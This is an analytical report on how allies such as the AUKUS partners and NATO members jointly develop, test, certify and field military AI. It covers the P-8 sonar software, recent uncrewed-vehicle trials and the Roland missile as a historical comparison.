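# Joint Development of Military AI by Allies: Shared Testing, Common Standards and the Transfer of Risk

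## How allies build and test military AI

Allied states increasingly design military artificial intelligence (AI) together instead of building their own or buying each other's. In July 2025, during Exercise Talisman Sabre, an Australian P-8A Poseidon, a submarine-hunting patrol aircraft, ran AI that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States had developed jointly under their AUKUS partnership. According to the Australian Department of Defence, the software analysed data from all three countries' sonobuoys, the listening buoys that such aircraft drop into the sea.

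When allies develop military AI together, questions arise about who tests a system, whose standard it must meet, and which government is responsible if it mistakes a whale for a submarine or the reverse.

The public record partly answers the first question. The Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025) lists the two partner nations and the Australian agencies that worked on the system, including the navy, the air force and the Defence Science and Technology Group. Michael Moore, the Australian project lead, described trying new versions of the algorithms "against each other" in March 2025 during Black Widow, a US Navy exercise. Such a contest can show which version is best, but to judge whether that version is good enough, testers need a standard, meaning a written, agreed specification to check results against, and the department named none. The only hint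 on the last question comes from Wing Commander Kate Conroy, the air force's responsible AI lead on the project, who called the AI "a helper, not a decider". If the crew decide, the state that commands them is presumably the first to be held responsible, though two other states helped write the software. The law on sharing that responsibility is a separate subject.

### From requirement to fielding

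A new weapon usually starts as a requirement, an armed force's statement of what the system must do and in what conditions. An anti-submarine aid, for example, might have to pick out a certain class of submarine at a certain range in a noisy sea.

Developmental testing runs alongside design. Engineers try out parts and prototypes, find faults and fix them. The US Department of Defense's guidebook on this stage, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), recommends sending results back to the designers and to the people planning how troops will use the system, so that any mismatch between the design and the plans is found early. For autonomous systems, the US Department of Defense (2025) also recommends assurance cases. An assurance case has three parts: a claim ("this model finds submarines reliably in shallow water"), evidence that bears on the claim, and an argument for why evidence gathered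 in a test should hold in real use. The argument is easy to skip, although much of the trouble with AI lies in whether test results hold in real use.

Operational testing then checks whether the system works for ordinary crews in conditions like those of war. In the United States, test agencies separate from the developer run it and judge effectiveness, suitability, survivability and, for weapons, lethality. Some systems also go through live-fire tests, which focus on the risk of casualties among the system's own users. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the live-fire test plans, according to *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide from DAU, the department's acquisition school.

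Certification is the formal decision by an authority that a system meets stated requirements. For anything that flies, these include airworthiness.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This legal check is called a weapons review. Australia and the United Kingdom are parties to the Protocol. The United States signed but never ratified it, and reviews weapons under its own policy. Article 36 does not require states to share their reviews, even with allies. It is also debatable whether software that only sorts sonar data counts as a weapon, means or method of warfare, so one partner's lawyers might review a joint product that another's do not.

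The last step is the decision to field a system. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) separates this step from testing and evaluation. Testing produces data, and evaluation assesses the data against criteria. Whoever decides on fielding, usually someone outside the test organisation, then weighs that assessment against operational need, cost and schedule. A government at war may accept a mediocre result that a government at peace would reject. Allies can therefore agree on every number in a test report and still reach different decisions without any of them making a mistake.

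In practice the stages overlap, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Test and Evaluation (T&E)* guidance, updated in January 2026, calls for more overlap, with testing continuing through a system's life instead of serving as a gate at the end. In an alliance, each state still sets its own requirement and certifies, reviews and fields systems for itself. It may accept an ally's test evidence or certification in place of its own, which is usually called recognition, but that choice is also national. Officials owe their assurances to people at home. The British directive on the subject, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), lists the department's leadership, its staff, Parliament and the public as those whom it must assure, but does not list allies.

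Britain and Australia, for example, both helped develop the P-8 software, but by June 2026, nearly a year after Australia flew it on its own aircraft, Britain had not yet done so. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Boeing P-8* (2026), a written answer to Parliament dated 10 June, the minister Luke Pollard said that the ministry plans to fly the same algorithms on British P-8s "in the future".

### Why AI is harder to test

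In conventional software, programmers write the rules, and a tester can compare each rule with the requirement. The P-8 project uses machine-learning models, which learn their rules from patterns in training data, so testers have to infer those rules from how the models behave on examples. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI, also states that training on the same data several times can produce different models.

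Much then depends on the examples. Under the manual, developers train the model on a training set and tune it on a validation set. Developers and testers share a test set, so that both measure the same thing. The testers also hold an independent test set that the developers never see. It shares no examples with the other sets and includes some conditions that are new to the model. This arrangement is sensible but difficult for a joint programme. If three governments pool their sonobuoy recordings to build a model, one of them has to keep some recordings back, and the other two have to trust its selection.

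The choice of measure matters as much. In an invented example, a model classifies 10,000 sounds, of which 100 come from submarines. It raises 150 alarms, and 90 are correct.

- Recall, the share of real submarines that it catches, is 90 out of 100, or 90%.
- Precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is 90 out of 150, or 60%.
- Accuracy, the share of all sounds that it labels correctly, is 9,930 out of 10,000, or 99.3%.

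The last figure is high, but a model that never raised an alarm would score 99%. US testers must report measures such as these in their test strategy, but the manual leaves programmes to tailor them to the mission. A navy guarding the approaches to its submarine base may care most about recall, while one with few aircraft to send after false alarms may care about precision. Two allies could therefore both require "90%" but apply it to different measures.

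Machine-learning models also depend on the conditions their training data covered. Mechanical parts tend to fail in predictable, repeatable ways, whereas AI failures vary with context and are hard to foresee, according to *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025). For example, sound travels differently through warm shallow water than through cold deep water, so a model trained mostly on recordings from one ocean may perform worse in another. Pooled recordings from three navies should cover more of the world's water than any one navy's archive. But a good test result in one partner's waters is weaker evidence that the model will work for a partner that operates elsewhere.

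The UK Ministry of Defence expects that some software-defined or highly automated systems may need updating within minutes or hours, rather than the weeks, months or years that were once normal. For a tester, each retrained model is a new item to test. The US Department of Defense therefore tells programmes to monitor fielded systems, detect drift (a growing gap between the data a model meets and the data it learned from), set criteria that trigger fresh testing, and be able to return to an earlier version. Retesting is harder when allies share models. *AUKUS* (2026), a UK Ministry of Defence written answer of 2 June, describes early versions of an AI "toolbox" with which the three partners can train, retrain and share models quickly. If Britain tests a model in June and Australia retrains it in August, Britain's test results are for a version that Australia no longer uses.

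Richard, Frase and colleagues think that AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps using tools and memory, will make this worse. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices, extracted eight assumptions behind them, and concluded that agents weaken all eight. One assumption is that test evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change, but the behavior of an agent with memory can drift without any declared change. In one of their scenarios, a national system joins a coalition's shared network and brings its own rules of engagement, which makes the list of components that testers certified out of date. Richard and colleagues reasoned from documents and ran no systems, so the problem is plausible but not yet measured. The concern is still timely. The US manual, as issued in December 2024, excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature.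 In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose AI agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options.

### AUKUS and NATO

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced AUKUS in September 2021. Pillar I is Australia's acquisition of nuclear-powered, conventionally armed submarines. The AI work falls under Pillar II, which covers other advanced technology. The Australian Department of Defence lists its areas as quantum technology, cyber, electronic warfare, undersea warfare, autonomy and AI, and hypersonic weapons and defences against them. In May 2026 the three defence ministers announced Pillar II's first "signature project", payloads and supporting systems for uncrewed undersea vehicles, with deliveries from 2027. The partners are still running trials, most recently off California in October 2026, as Singsit (2026) reported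 in *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California*.

The AI work is based on a 2024 project arrangement. Its scope, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's second *AUKUS* answer (2026), includes joint development and a commitment to "evaluate and improve the resilience and dependability of autonomous systems". This gives the partners a shared purpose for testing but doesn't commit them to a shared method. Outsiders can see little of what the partners have done under the arrangement. David Nockels, who leads Pillar II in the Australian system, acknowledged in the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar* in mid-2026 that much of the work is classified. Fuller accounts of what happens when allies build together cover older weapons, such as the Roland missile of the 1970s, and apply to AI only by analogy.

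NATO, an alliance of 32 North American and European states founded in 1949, has long experience of writing common standards. Its members use them to pursue interoperability, the ability of different nations' forces and equipment to work together. NATO's *Standardization* page gives examples such as ammunition sizes, rail gauges and the words troops use to talk to one another. The main instrument is the standardisation agreement, or STANAG, in which member nations agree to implement a standard, in whole or in part, with or without reservations.

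A NATO standardisation agreement (STANAG) produces less uniformity than its name suggests. Under the rules of NATO (2022), a member can respond to a draft in six ways: ratify and implement now, ratify now and implement later, do either with reservations, decline to ratify, or decline to take part. It may change its response at any time. Each nation then applies the standard through its own regulations and procurement, while NATO's committees monitor progress and "encourage" slow members. The Czech Ministry of Defence's *Standardization in NATO* acknowledges that members fit this work to their own priorities. A standardisation recommendation (STANREC) is non-binding and covers useful practices unrelated to interoperability.

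A NATO test standard for AI would not automatically cover all of AUKUS, because Australia is not a NATO member. NATO may invite Australia to adopt a STANAG but does not ask it to ratify one. NATO also reviews its standards at least every five years, while AI software may change within hours. This is less of a problem because a good standard specifies the test method rather than the model being tested, but the method must still work after five years of change in AI.

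### Principles, standards and norms

When governments talk about "shared standards" for military AI, they often mean shared principles, which are statements of values. The British Ministry of Defence published five principles for AI in 2022. *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*, an entry in AGORA's archive of AI rules, lists them as human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The Pentagon also has five, including "reliable". The two allies therefore agree that AI should be reliable, but this agreement doesn't specify what testers should measure or what score is enough.

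A standard sets specific test requirements, such as a minimum recall on withheld recordings, in named sea conditions, over a set number of trials. National directives come between principles and standards. Britain's JSP 936 of 2024, for example, turns the principles into duties for Ministry of Defence staff. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) traces the sequence from principles to directives to standards.

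A norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct, whether or not it is written down or binding. For example, allies might expect each other not to hide the failures of software they hand over. Norms can hold where no standard exists, and a state can sign a standard but ignore the norm behind it, for instance by running the agreed test and withholding an embarrassing result.

### Two hypotheses

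One hypothesis is that joint development spreads common standards. Partners who build a model together have to compare versions of it, which requires common data and a common measure. Once they have settled on these, they are likely to write them down and use them again. In 2023 *AUKUS Pillar Two*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommended that the AUKUS partners start early on consistent standards for AI, from technical safety protocols to acquisition requirements. Such standards could grow out of activities like the AI toolbox and the contest between algorithms on Black Widow.

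The rival hypothesis is that joint development transfers risk by shifting harm, cost or blame from one partner to another. One partner may fly immature software first while the others watch. A partner with less access to code or data may have to take an ally's word that a system is safe. Older programmes have had this access problem. CSIS described two teams at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida that reprogrammed the F-35's electronic-warfare systems, one for the US Air Force and one for allies including Australia and Britain. The teams had the same mission, but regulations made it extremely difficult for their engineers to work together.

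Both hypotheses can be true of one programme, and the P-8 software may be an example. Pollard told Parliament that Britain was already benefiting from data, insights and "operational learnings" from its partners' use of the algorithms. Sharing these might produce common evidence and eventually a common way of testing. It also means that other countries' crews encountered the early errors while British crews waited. The order has varied, though. In December 2023 the UK government reported that US patrol aircraft had used British-supplied algorithms to process data for the first time, so Americans flew British software before Australians flew the joint version. Pollard's answer leaves open whether the Royal Air Force will accept its partners' results or repeat the tests, and whether those who flew first got anything in return.

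## What counts as co-development

Governments use "joint development" loosely. When the AUKUS defence ministers announced their undersea-drone project in Singapore in May 2026, the UK government's *Cutting-edge underwater tech for AUKUS forces to be developed through landmark partnership* called it "the joint development of transformational tech". A few weeks later David Nockels, the Pillar II lead in Canberra, told companies that each country would first develop its own equipment and let the other two buy it. He expects joint work to follow, so both descriptions may turn out to be right. But a country that helps design a system knows much more about how it behaves than one that buys it.

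Strictly, two or more states co-develop a system when they share its design, funding or engineering. Governments also call several arrangements between co-development and simple purchase "joint". These arrangements fit on a five-step scale, and each step has a test that a programme passes or fails. For AI, it also matters who sees the training data, the model and the test results.

| Step | Test | Training data | Model | Test results |
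|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Did the buyer come in after another state or its companies had settled the design? | Seller keeps it | Buyer runs it but may not be able to inspect it | Buyer sees what the contract provides, plus its own tests |
| Shared data | Has one partner trained or tested a model on data that another collected? | Partners see what each puts in | Each may keep its own | Each may keep its own |
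| Joint trial | Have the partners run their systems together, in conditions they agreed? | Each may keep its own | Each may keep its own | All see how the systems worked together; detailed logs may stay at home |
| Interchangeable national products | Does one partner's product work on another's equipment without a redesign? | Maker keeps it | Travels inside the product, perhaps sealed | All need the results on fit; the maker may keep those on performance |
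| Joint design | Did engineers from at least two states settle the requirement and the design together? | Open to those who do the work | Open to those who do the work | Open to those who do the work |

The table lists the minimum each arrangement requires. A partner can disclose more, and even in a joint programme one partner can deny another's engineers access to its code.

Forms of co-development can be ranked by how much design work the allies share, but sharing more design does not always give testers more access to data. Two navies that only pool sonar recordings can inspect each other's data. If they instead fit each other's finished sensors to their submarines, their industrial relationship is closer, but they may see no training data.

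### Programmes outside AUKUS

NATO's purchase of Maven is the clearest example of buying rather than co-developing. In March 2025 the NATO Communications and Information Agency, which procures the alliance's computer systems, bought a version of the Maven Smart System from the US company Palantir. The software merges intelligence from many sources and helps headquarters staff find targets and plan operations. NATO took about six months to go from requirement to contract. Its members did not design the product together, so they have access to what Palantir learned while building it for the Pentagon only as far as the contract or goodwill allows. One advantage of buying as a group is that members can agree on a single set of tests for a single product.

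The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which is developing uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters, is harder to classify. Two US companies, General Atomics and Anduril, each flew a prototype in 2025. The Netherlands agreed to join in October of that year, after both companies had settled their first designs. The Dutch are therefore closer to buyers than designers of those aircraft, though an early partner may get some say over later models. Australia took another route with the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed there with the Australian air force. If one fighter could command both Ghost Bats and the American jets, the two would count as interchangeable national products.

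The Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) meets the test for joint design. Britain, Italy and Japan agreed in December 2022 to build one fighter instead of pursuing separate national plans. A year later they signed a treaty to set up a common agency, and they aim to bring the aircraft into service in 2035. In 2025 their lead companies formed a joint company, Edgewing, which they own equally. France, Germany and Spain also planned to design the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) jointly, as a new fighter with accompanying drones and a network to link them. But through 2025 the French manufacturer Dassault argued openly over control of the fighter's design with its partner and rival Airbus, which represents Germany and Spain, and the governments ended the year without deciding on the next phase. FCAS was therefore intended as joint design, but the partners had not settled how much they would share.

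NATO's Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA) doesn't belong on the scale, because it develops no system of its own. NATO leaders agreed to create it in 2021 to draw start-ups and researchers into defence work. It sets challenges and gives the winners grants, coaching and access to test centres in member countries. A company from one member state can therefore test its product at a site in another while keeping its data and model.

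### AUKUS trials, 2023 to 2026

The AUKUS partners started their AI work near the top of the scale. On 28 April 2023, at Upavon in Wiltshire, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory organised a trial in which AI-enabled systems from Australia, Britain and the United States operated as a swarm to detect and track military targets. The US Department of Defense's *AUKUS Partners Demonstrate Advanced Capabilities Trial* reports that the partners exchanged AI models and retrained them together while the drones were in the air. The department also described sharing the data behind the models. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) added that the partners used the exchanged models on the three nations' drones. If the AI was as jointly developed as both departments reported, the trial meets every test on the scale except purchase.

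Engineers normally train a model on the ground, test it, and then load it onto a drone. At Upavon they updated models "at the edge", meaning on or near the aircraft instead of in a distant data centre. This appeals to militaries because a model that misses a new type of vehicle could learn from fresh images during the same flight. But a model needs to be retested each time it is retrained, and when that happens during a flight, the need arises before testers can see the new version. Neither department's announcement includes figures for targets found, missed or mistaken. Upavon is therefore good evidence that three countries can exchange and retrain models, but very weak evidence that the models were any good.

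The United States Studies Centre's *Impact and effort* (2026) describes later trials on robotic vehicles in contested environments and within the US-led Project Convergence experiments. In October 2024 the partners remotely controlled each other's autonomous systems. Operators at Jervis Bay in Australia directed systems off the US coast, while operators in the United States directed systems near Jervis Bay.

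At Talisman Sabre in July 2025, the partners used the sonar software on the P-8 and put AI on air, land and sea robots. The robots helped detect, disrupt and delay an amphibious landing at Shoalwater Bay, with simulated strikes. Nockels described the AI models as trilaterally developed, so this was joint design as well as a joint trial.

Operators in Australia also made contact with Excalibur, a 12-metre British uncrewed submarine, while it was in British waters. Official accounts differ on what they did with it. The Royal Navy (2025) described a successful test of the ability to communicate with the submerged vessel, though its headline was about controlling it, while Nockels said that an operating centre in Australia had controlled it. The Australians could do either without seeing the data or code behind Excalibur's own software, so even remote control, a high form of interoperability,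 teaches an ally little about how a partner's system was built.

The late-2025 round of Maritime Big Play, the AUKUS series of exercises with uncrewed systems, brought more than 200 military personnel, scientists and company staff to Australia's east coast to try out about 30 industry systems in a tactical setting. Speartooth, a large underwater vehicle from the Australian company C2 Robotics, served as a test bed for payloads from across the partnership. Companies adapted their products during the exercise, as they would in developmental testing.

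In March 2026, at the British Army's Warfighting Experiment on Salisbury Plain, the partners flew drones and passed mission and sensor data through a shared command hub in near real time. The Australian Department of Defence describes live data-sharing, which can show a commander where a vehicle is now, for example. Engineers need stored recordings, with labels stating what each one shows, to train or test a model. The experiment therefore counts as a joint trial and does not meet the shared-data step.

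The partners continued their work at sea in summer 2026, taking undersea vehicles to Exercise Rim of the Pacific off Hawaii in July. During Lanternfish, a six-week exercise off Australia that summer, the three navies worked on joining many types of autonomous vehicle and sensor into one surveillance network, according to Rafidiarimanda (2026), in *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway*.

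On 13 September 2026, the British uncrewed submarine Excalibur launched a US Mk 48 heavyweight torpedo at a test range in Scotland. Neither Britain nor the United States had fired a torpedo from an uncrewed submarine before. The UK Prime Minister's Office called this a "live firing" in *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026), but it was an exercise torpedo, and the US Navy's stated focus was on proving the interfaces between weapon and vehicle (Allison, *British drone submarine fires torpedo off Scotland*, 2026). Officials said the launch validated the mechanical, electrical and software integration (Naval Today, *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial*, 2026). The torpedo is a joint US-Australian product, so a weapon from two partners worked on the third partner's vehicle, which makes this the clearest example in Pillar II of interchangeable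 national products.

The test was also narrow. Engineers had to show that the torpedo fitted, exchanged data with Excalibur and launched safely. Whether an uncrewed submarine can find and identify the right target is a separate question that is much harder to test. None of these accounts describes Excalibur choosing a target or reports who gave the order to fire. The next phase, Project CUTLASS, moves to Anduril's Dive-XL underwater vehicle and covers command and control as well as "tactical employment scenarios", which are closer to the problem of finding and identifying targets.

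The most recent trials, another round of Maritime Big Play, took place off San Diego in October 2026. The partners used crewed and uncrewed systems together to practise anti-submarine warfare, strike, resupply under threat and seabed warfare. Naval Today's *Three new sensor payloads to help AUKUS UUVs detect underwater threats* (2026) reported that Britain led the anti-submarine part and brought 13 uncrewed surface vessels, four underwater gliders and two practice targets from six companies.

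The British firm Decision Analysis Services showed software that lets a group of underwater vehicles divide up tasks with less direction from a headquarters, for use where communications fail. *UK Defence Firms Showcase Underwater Tech at AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (Newsroom America, 2026), a reprint of a government release, presents this as British innovation in support of Pillar II. The software is a national product shown in a joint trial. A demonstration proves less about this kind of software than about most, because each vehicle's behaviour depends on what the others do, and a week at sea covers few of the possible combinations.

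Most of these exercises were joint trials rather than joint design. The strongest cases of joint design, Upavon and the P-8 work, both involved software, which partners can copy, retrain and send back at little cost. Joint design is harder for a submarine or a torpedo, which already has an owner, a factory and a budget by the time the allies start working together.

In February 2026, the Royal Navy's *AUKUS nations to build on last year's successes* listed three priorities for the year: shared command-and-control software, an "autonomous baseline" to give the three nations a common approach, and an AUKUS test and reference environment for simulating real operations. If all three countries tested their models in the same simulation, they would have a common measure even if they had designed nothing together. The navy did not specify who would supply the simulation's data or set the pass marks,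 and these choices would determine how much the results meant to each partner.

Pillar II offers a simple precedent in another field. In June and July 2025 the partners brought four Australian and four American quantum clocks to the US Naval Research Laboratory in Washington and compared them under various environmental conditions. Clocks are easy to compare because everyone agrees on what a second is, but there is no equally settled definition of a submarine-like noise.

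### The first signature project

In AUKUS usage, a signature project is a flagship project that all three governments fund. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said at the launch on 30 May 2026 that it meant "the three countries putting real money" into the work, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Opening remarks AUKUS Defence Ministers' Meeting, Singapore* (2026). The British share is £150 million. The money pays for payloads, which are the sensors, weapons and other equipment that an uncrewed undersea vehicle carries, and for the systems that support them. The Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers' meeting held in Singapore* lists the ministers' purposes, including protecting seabed cables and pipelines, surveillance, strike, logistics and mine countermeasures.

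Nockels told industry that in the first stage each country develops payloads through its own system, focusing on a different type of effect, and makes them "available for procurement by each partner nation". Deliveries start in 2027. To meet that date, Australia is concentrating on payloads already under consideration for its national programme. Joint development and production come in later stages, for which Nockels gave no dates.

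Britain will lead work on three payloads for all three fleets: a synthetic aperture sonar, a deployable anti-submarine sensor, and a deployable "non-kinetic effector", which acts on a target by means other than physical impact or explosion.

The first stage falls on the scale at interchangeable national products. For any single payload, it may be close to a purchase. If Britain buys a sensor that Australia was already considering for itself, British engineers probably had little say in the requirement. The funding doesn't change this much, because three governments that each pay for their own payloads are not funding them jointly. The partners do have to design the interface between payload and vehicle together.

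Because payloads must connect to vehicles, the three navies have a strong reason to share tests of whether the two fit together. Suppose they end up with nine payloads and five types of vehicle. Without a common interface, engineers must test each payload on each vehicle, a total of 45 pairings. With one, they can check each payload and each vehicle against the same specification, which takes 14 checks plus some spot tests of real pairings. The saving grows with every new payload. The project can hardly work without such a standard, so its first stage should produce common standards and common tests for fit.

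A sonar's performance also depends on the vehicle that carries it. A synthetic aperture sonar builds a sharp picture by combining echoes collected as the vehicle moves, so the vehicle must travel steadily and track its own position precisely. The same sonar could pass every interface check on an American vehicle and still produce poorer images than on the British one. A model trained on the British images might then miss objects that it caught in British trials. Officials have not published how much AI the three payloads will contain, but Britain intends the package to "detect and classify threats", and navies now use machine learning for that sort of classification.

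So somebody has to test how each payload performs on each fleet's vehicles, in the waters where that fleet operates. Nockels's webinar covered funding, contracts and delivery dates but not who would do the testing. The maker could test and the buyer accept the results, each buyer could test again, or the partners could test together. The 2027 date favours the first option, because repeating tests takes time. The buyer is best placed to ask for evidence before it signs, but the maker has a commercial reason to emphasise its good results. Even a maker willing to share its evidence may face legal limits, because classified payloads for undersea drones were still outside the partners' licence-free trade arrangements in June 2026, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project* (2026).

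Shared performance testing becomes much more natural in the later stages, because partners who write one requirement for one trilateral payload have to agree on what counts as a detection, how many misses they will tolerate, and whose recordings to hold back for the final test. In the first stage, each country can decide these things alone.

Britain and the United States opened a second channel in September 2026, when they launched work on an AI and autonomy partnership between the UK Ministry of Defence's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. It is meant to speed up "trusted, interoperable capabilities". Australia is not a member, so if the two offices agree on testing methods there, it may end up adopting methods it did not help write.

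### From trials to users

Critics of Pillar II have mostly complained about delivery. In January 2026 the United States Studies Centre, a research centre in Sydney, noted a growing view that the initiative was a "solution in search of a problem" with too wide an agenda, though the centre itself saw progress. John Healey, then Britain's defence secretary, admitted at the May launch that "we talked too much and delivered too little", but said this had now changed.

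*Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver*, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) on 3 December 2026, makes the complaint more sharply. Its author, Bryce Barros, a non-resident Defence Fellow whose views are not necessarily the institute's, argues that successful experiments do not by themselves put equipment into the hands of military users. Unless good results feed into decisions on development, purchase and fielding, he argues, Pillar II may not reliably produce capability. Barros wants the partners to begin with a shared operational problem, check whether existing equipment or tactics already solve it, and experiment only on the part that remains unsolved.

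Nockels had answered earlier critics in the mid-2026 webinar, saying the charge that Pillar II had delivered nothing in five years "could not be further from the truth". The difficulty, Nockels said, was that much of the work is classified. This is a fair reply to people who infer from a thin public record that little is happening, but a weaker one to Barros, who accepts that the experiments happen and asks what becomes of them. Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because secrecy could hide fielded systems as easily as failed ones. But most of the examples Nockels offered were tests, demonstrations and exercises, and the signature project has yet to deliver its first payload.

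Barros would judge success by performance against agreed operational requirements and by the time from an agreed need to first fielding. If three countries agree on a requirement, a trial can show that a system failed to meet it. Without one, a trial is only a demonstration, and the 30 products of late 2025 or the vehicles off San Diego can all look like successes. The second measure needs a starting date. For the P-8 software, the public record has only later milestones, such as the algorithm contest in March 2025 and the first Australian flight that July, and doesn't include the date on which the three countries agreed what they needed the software to do.

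## Sharing tests and test data

Once three countries agree on what a sonar model must detect, one of them has to test it and the other two have to decide how much to rely on the results. Governments use the term "shared testing" for several arrangements, some of which require far more trust than others.

The simplest form of sharing is range use, in which one state lends another a place to test. Canada, for example, tests the combat system of its submarine HMCS *Windsor* at an American undersea range in the Bahamas, and the Americans don't need to evaluate the submarine. In joint testing, the partners plan and run a test together and work from the same data. Recognition requires the most trust, because a state accepts an ally's result without repeating the test.

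A state can have any of these without the others. Two air forces could fly a joint test together and then report opposite conclusions, and a government can recognise a test that none of its people attended. It can also test an ally's product without involving the ally's government. According to the Department of Defense (2025), under the US Foreign Comparative Testing scheme the armed forces can buy just enough equipment for a test directly from a foreign company, with no international agreement.

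### The Roland missile

Roland was a French-German missile system for shooting down low-flying aircraft in good or bad weather. In January 1975 the US Army chose it over British, French and American rivals and gave Hughes Aircraft a $108.4 million contract to produce an American version, with Boeing as its partner. The Americans had watched seven live firings in 1973. Since the Europeans had already developed the system, the Army expected mainly to copy it.

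Malone (1980) interviewed people on the project for *Roland* and found that copying the system was most of the work. Engineers had expected to transfer about 25,000 documents but transferred more than 100,000. They had also expected to find American military-standard counterparts for 90% of the 68,230 parts, but at first found them for only 60%. European engineers were still changing the radar in 1977. The Army did not start testing the American version until early 1978, about three years into the four and a half years between selection and the production decision.

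In August 1979 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reported in *Evaluation of the Decision to Begin Production of the Roland Missile System* that the tests had gone badly. The Army required a 90% chance that Roland would run for 72 hours without repairs beyond the skills of its battery's own soldiers. An Army test agency calculated from the trials that the chance was very small, though the Army got a somewhat better figure by counting operating hours differently. In the cold, the system needed space heaters to work. When something broke, contractors' technicians usually replaced one major component after another until they found the faulty one. The estimated cost of initial spare parts rose from $29.8 million to $173 million, and that of the whole programme from $1.3 billion to $2.4 billion.

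The Secretary of Defense nevertheless approved limited production in June 1979. Army studies had preferred improved versions of two American missiles, Hawk and Chaparral, and a review group chaired by a senior Army official concluded that no combination of factors could outweigh Roland's cost. Other senior officials doubted that the alternatives would be ready in time. They also wanted the European allies to help produce the Patriot, a larger American air defence system, and cancelling Roland would have made this harder. The chairman of the Pentagon's review told GAO that Roland had qualified on its own merits and that the alliance was an additional consideration. GAO called the decision premature but conceded that it was difficult "to support or fault" because it rested largely on judgement.

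The United States cancelled Roland in the early 1980s, after a short production run that equipped one National Guard battalion. The cancellation doesn't prove the testers were right, because a government may drop a weapon whose cost has nearly doubled, regardless of the test results.

### How much retesting was necessary?

The Army's planning suggests that some of the testing was unnecessary. Testers at one point wanted 300 American firings. Budget officials were astonished that a supposedly finished missile needed so many, especially since two of the proposed shots, at full-size aircraft, would have cost half a million dollars each. Successive reviews cut the number to 200, then 100, then 60, and coordinated these with firings in Europe.

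But a cut of four-fifths could also mean that there was too little testing. GAO found in 1979 that the tests had not been rigorous enough to show how Roland would cope with the expected threat, and that the Army had done little testing in bad weather, a main reason for buying Roland. The number of firings is a poor guide to whether the testing was sufficient, because even many firings on clear days provide less evidence about performance in fog than a few firings in fog.

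The safety tests are the strongest argument for retesting. At White Sands in New Mexico, seven of eight European missiles developed cracks in their propellant, and their warheads leaked explosive. A missile with cracked propellant may explode on the launch rail. If the Americans had accepted European safety evidence, they might have missed this. Roland project officials replied that they did not expect the same fault in the American missile, because its design was different. That may have been true, but it undermines the case for accepting European results at all. If the designs differed that much, European successes did not predict American ones either.

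Some retesting came from different ideas about how to fight. American engineers wanted a more powerful radar transmitter to overcome enemy jamming. European engineers thought theirs was strong enough if crews used European tactics. Even an honestly conducted European test therefore might not show whether the radar met American needs.

Europeans did complain that the Americans took over the Roland test programme, which the partners had agreed to direct together. Malone blamed this partly on the size of the American test organisation and partly on deadlines from Congress, which left no time to investigate a failed test. *NATO Standardization and Interoperability* (Williams, Perry and Candy, 1978), a US Army handbook of lessons from joint programmes, reports that Europeans had hinted elsewhere that American testers favoured American systems. With Roland, though, much of the political pressure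 favoured the foreign system. Congressional staff who had supported buying it wanted it to succeed, and they pushed for a tight schedule.

Most of the retesting seems to have been necessary, because the Americans had built a different version for different conditions. Distrust explains the quarrels over who was in charge better than it explains the retesting. Malone blamed the early growth in costs chiefly on the Americans' underestimate of the work of transferring the technology, and much less on their belief that the European system was mature.

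If Australia retrains a shared sonar model on its own recordings, the result is rather like the American Roland, an ally's design with changed internals. Australian testers can use British tests of the earlier version to decide where to look for weaknesses, but they still need to run new tests. A great advantage of software is that partners can copy an unchanged model exactly, which Hughes and Boeing could not do with a missile system.

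### Agreements to accept results

The Roland partners agreed to recognize some of each other's test results. If a bench check showed that a component matched its counterpart in form, fit and function (it had the right shape, connected properly and did the same job), a successful operational test of the European component would also count for the United States, and vice versa. This saved a good deal of testing and is a sensible rule for a power supply, but it would be riskier for AI. Two sonar models can accept the same recordings, produce the same kind of answer and both detect 90% of submarines while missing different ones. To treat them as equivalent, testers would have to compare their errors as well as their scores.

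France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States took a broader approach. They wrote common methods, the International Test Operations Procedures, and agreed to accept each other's test data, so that a trial in one country could be used in another. A common procedure specifies how to run a test and what to record, but the four countries can still set different pass marks, so the same data from a German trial could meet Germany's requirements and fail Britain's. American munitions testers must also determine that an international procedure is technically equivalent to or better than a national one before they substitute it.

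NATO members have a separate agreement, STANAG 4107, to accept one another's government quality assurance. For example, Belgian officials could check machine guns leaving a Belgian factory for the US Army. These checks establish that each gun matches the approved design, but not that the design is good. The equivalent for AI would be to confirm that the model an ally delivers is the one that testers examined. This should be easy, since a computer can compare two files exactly.

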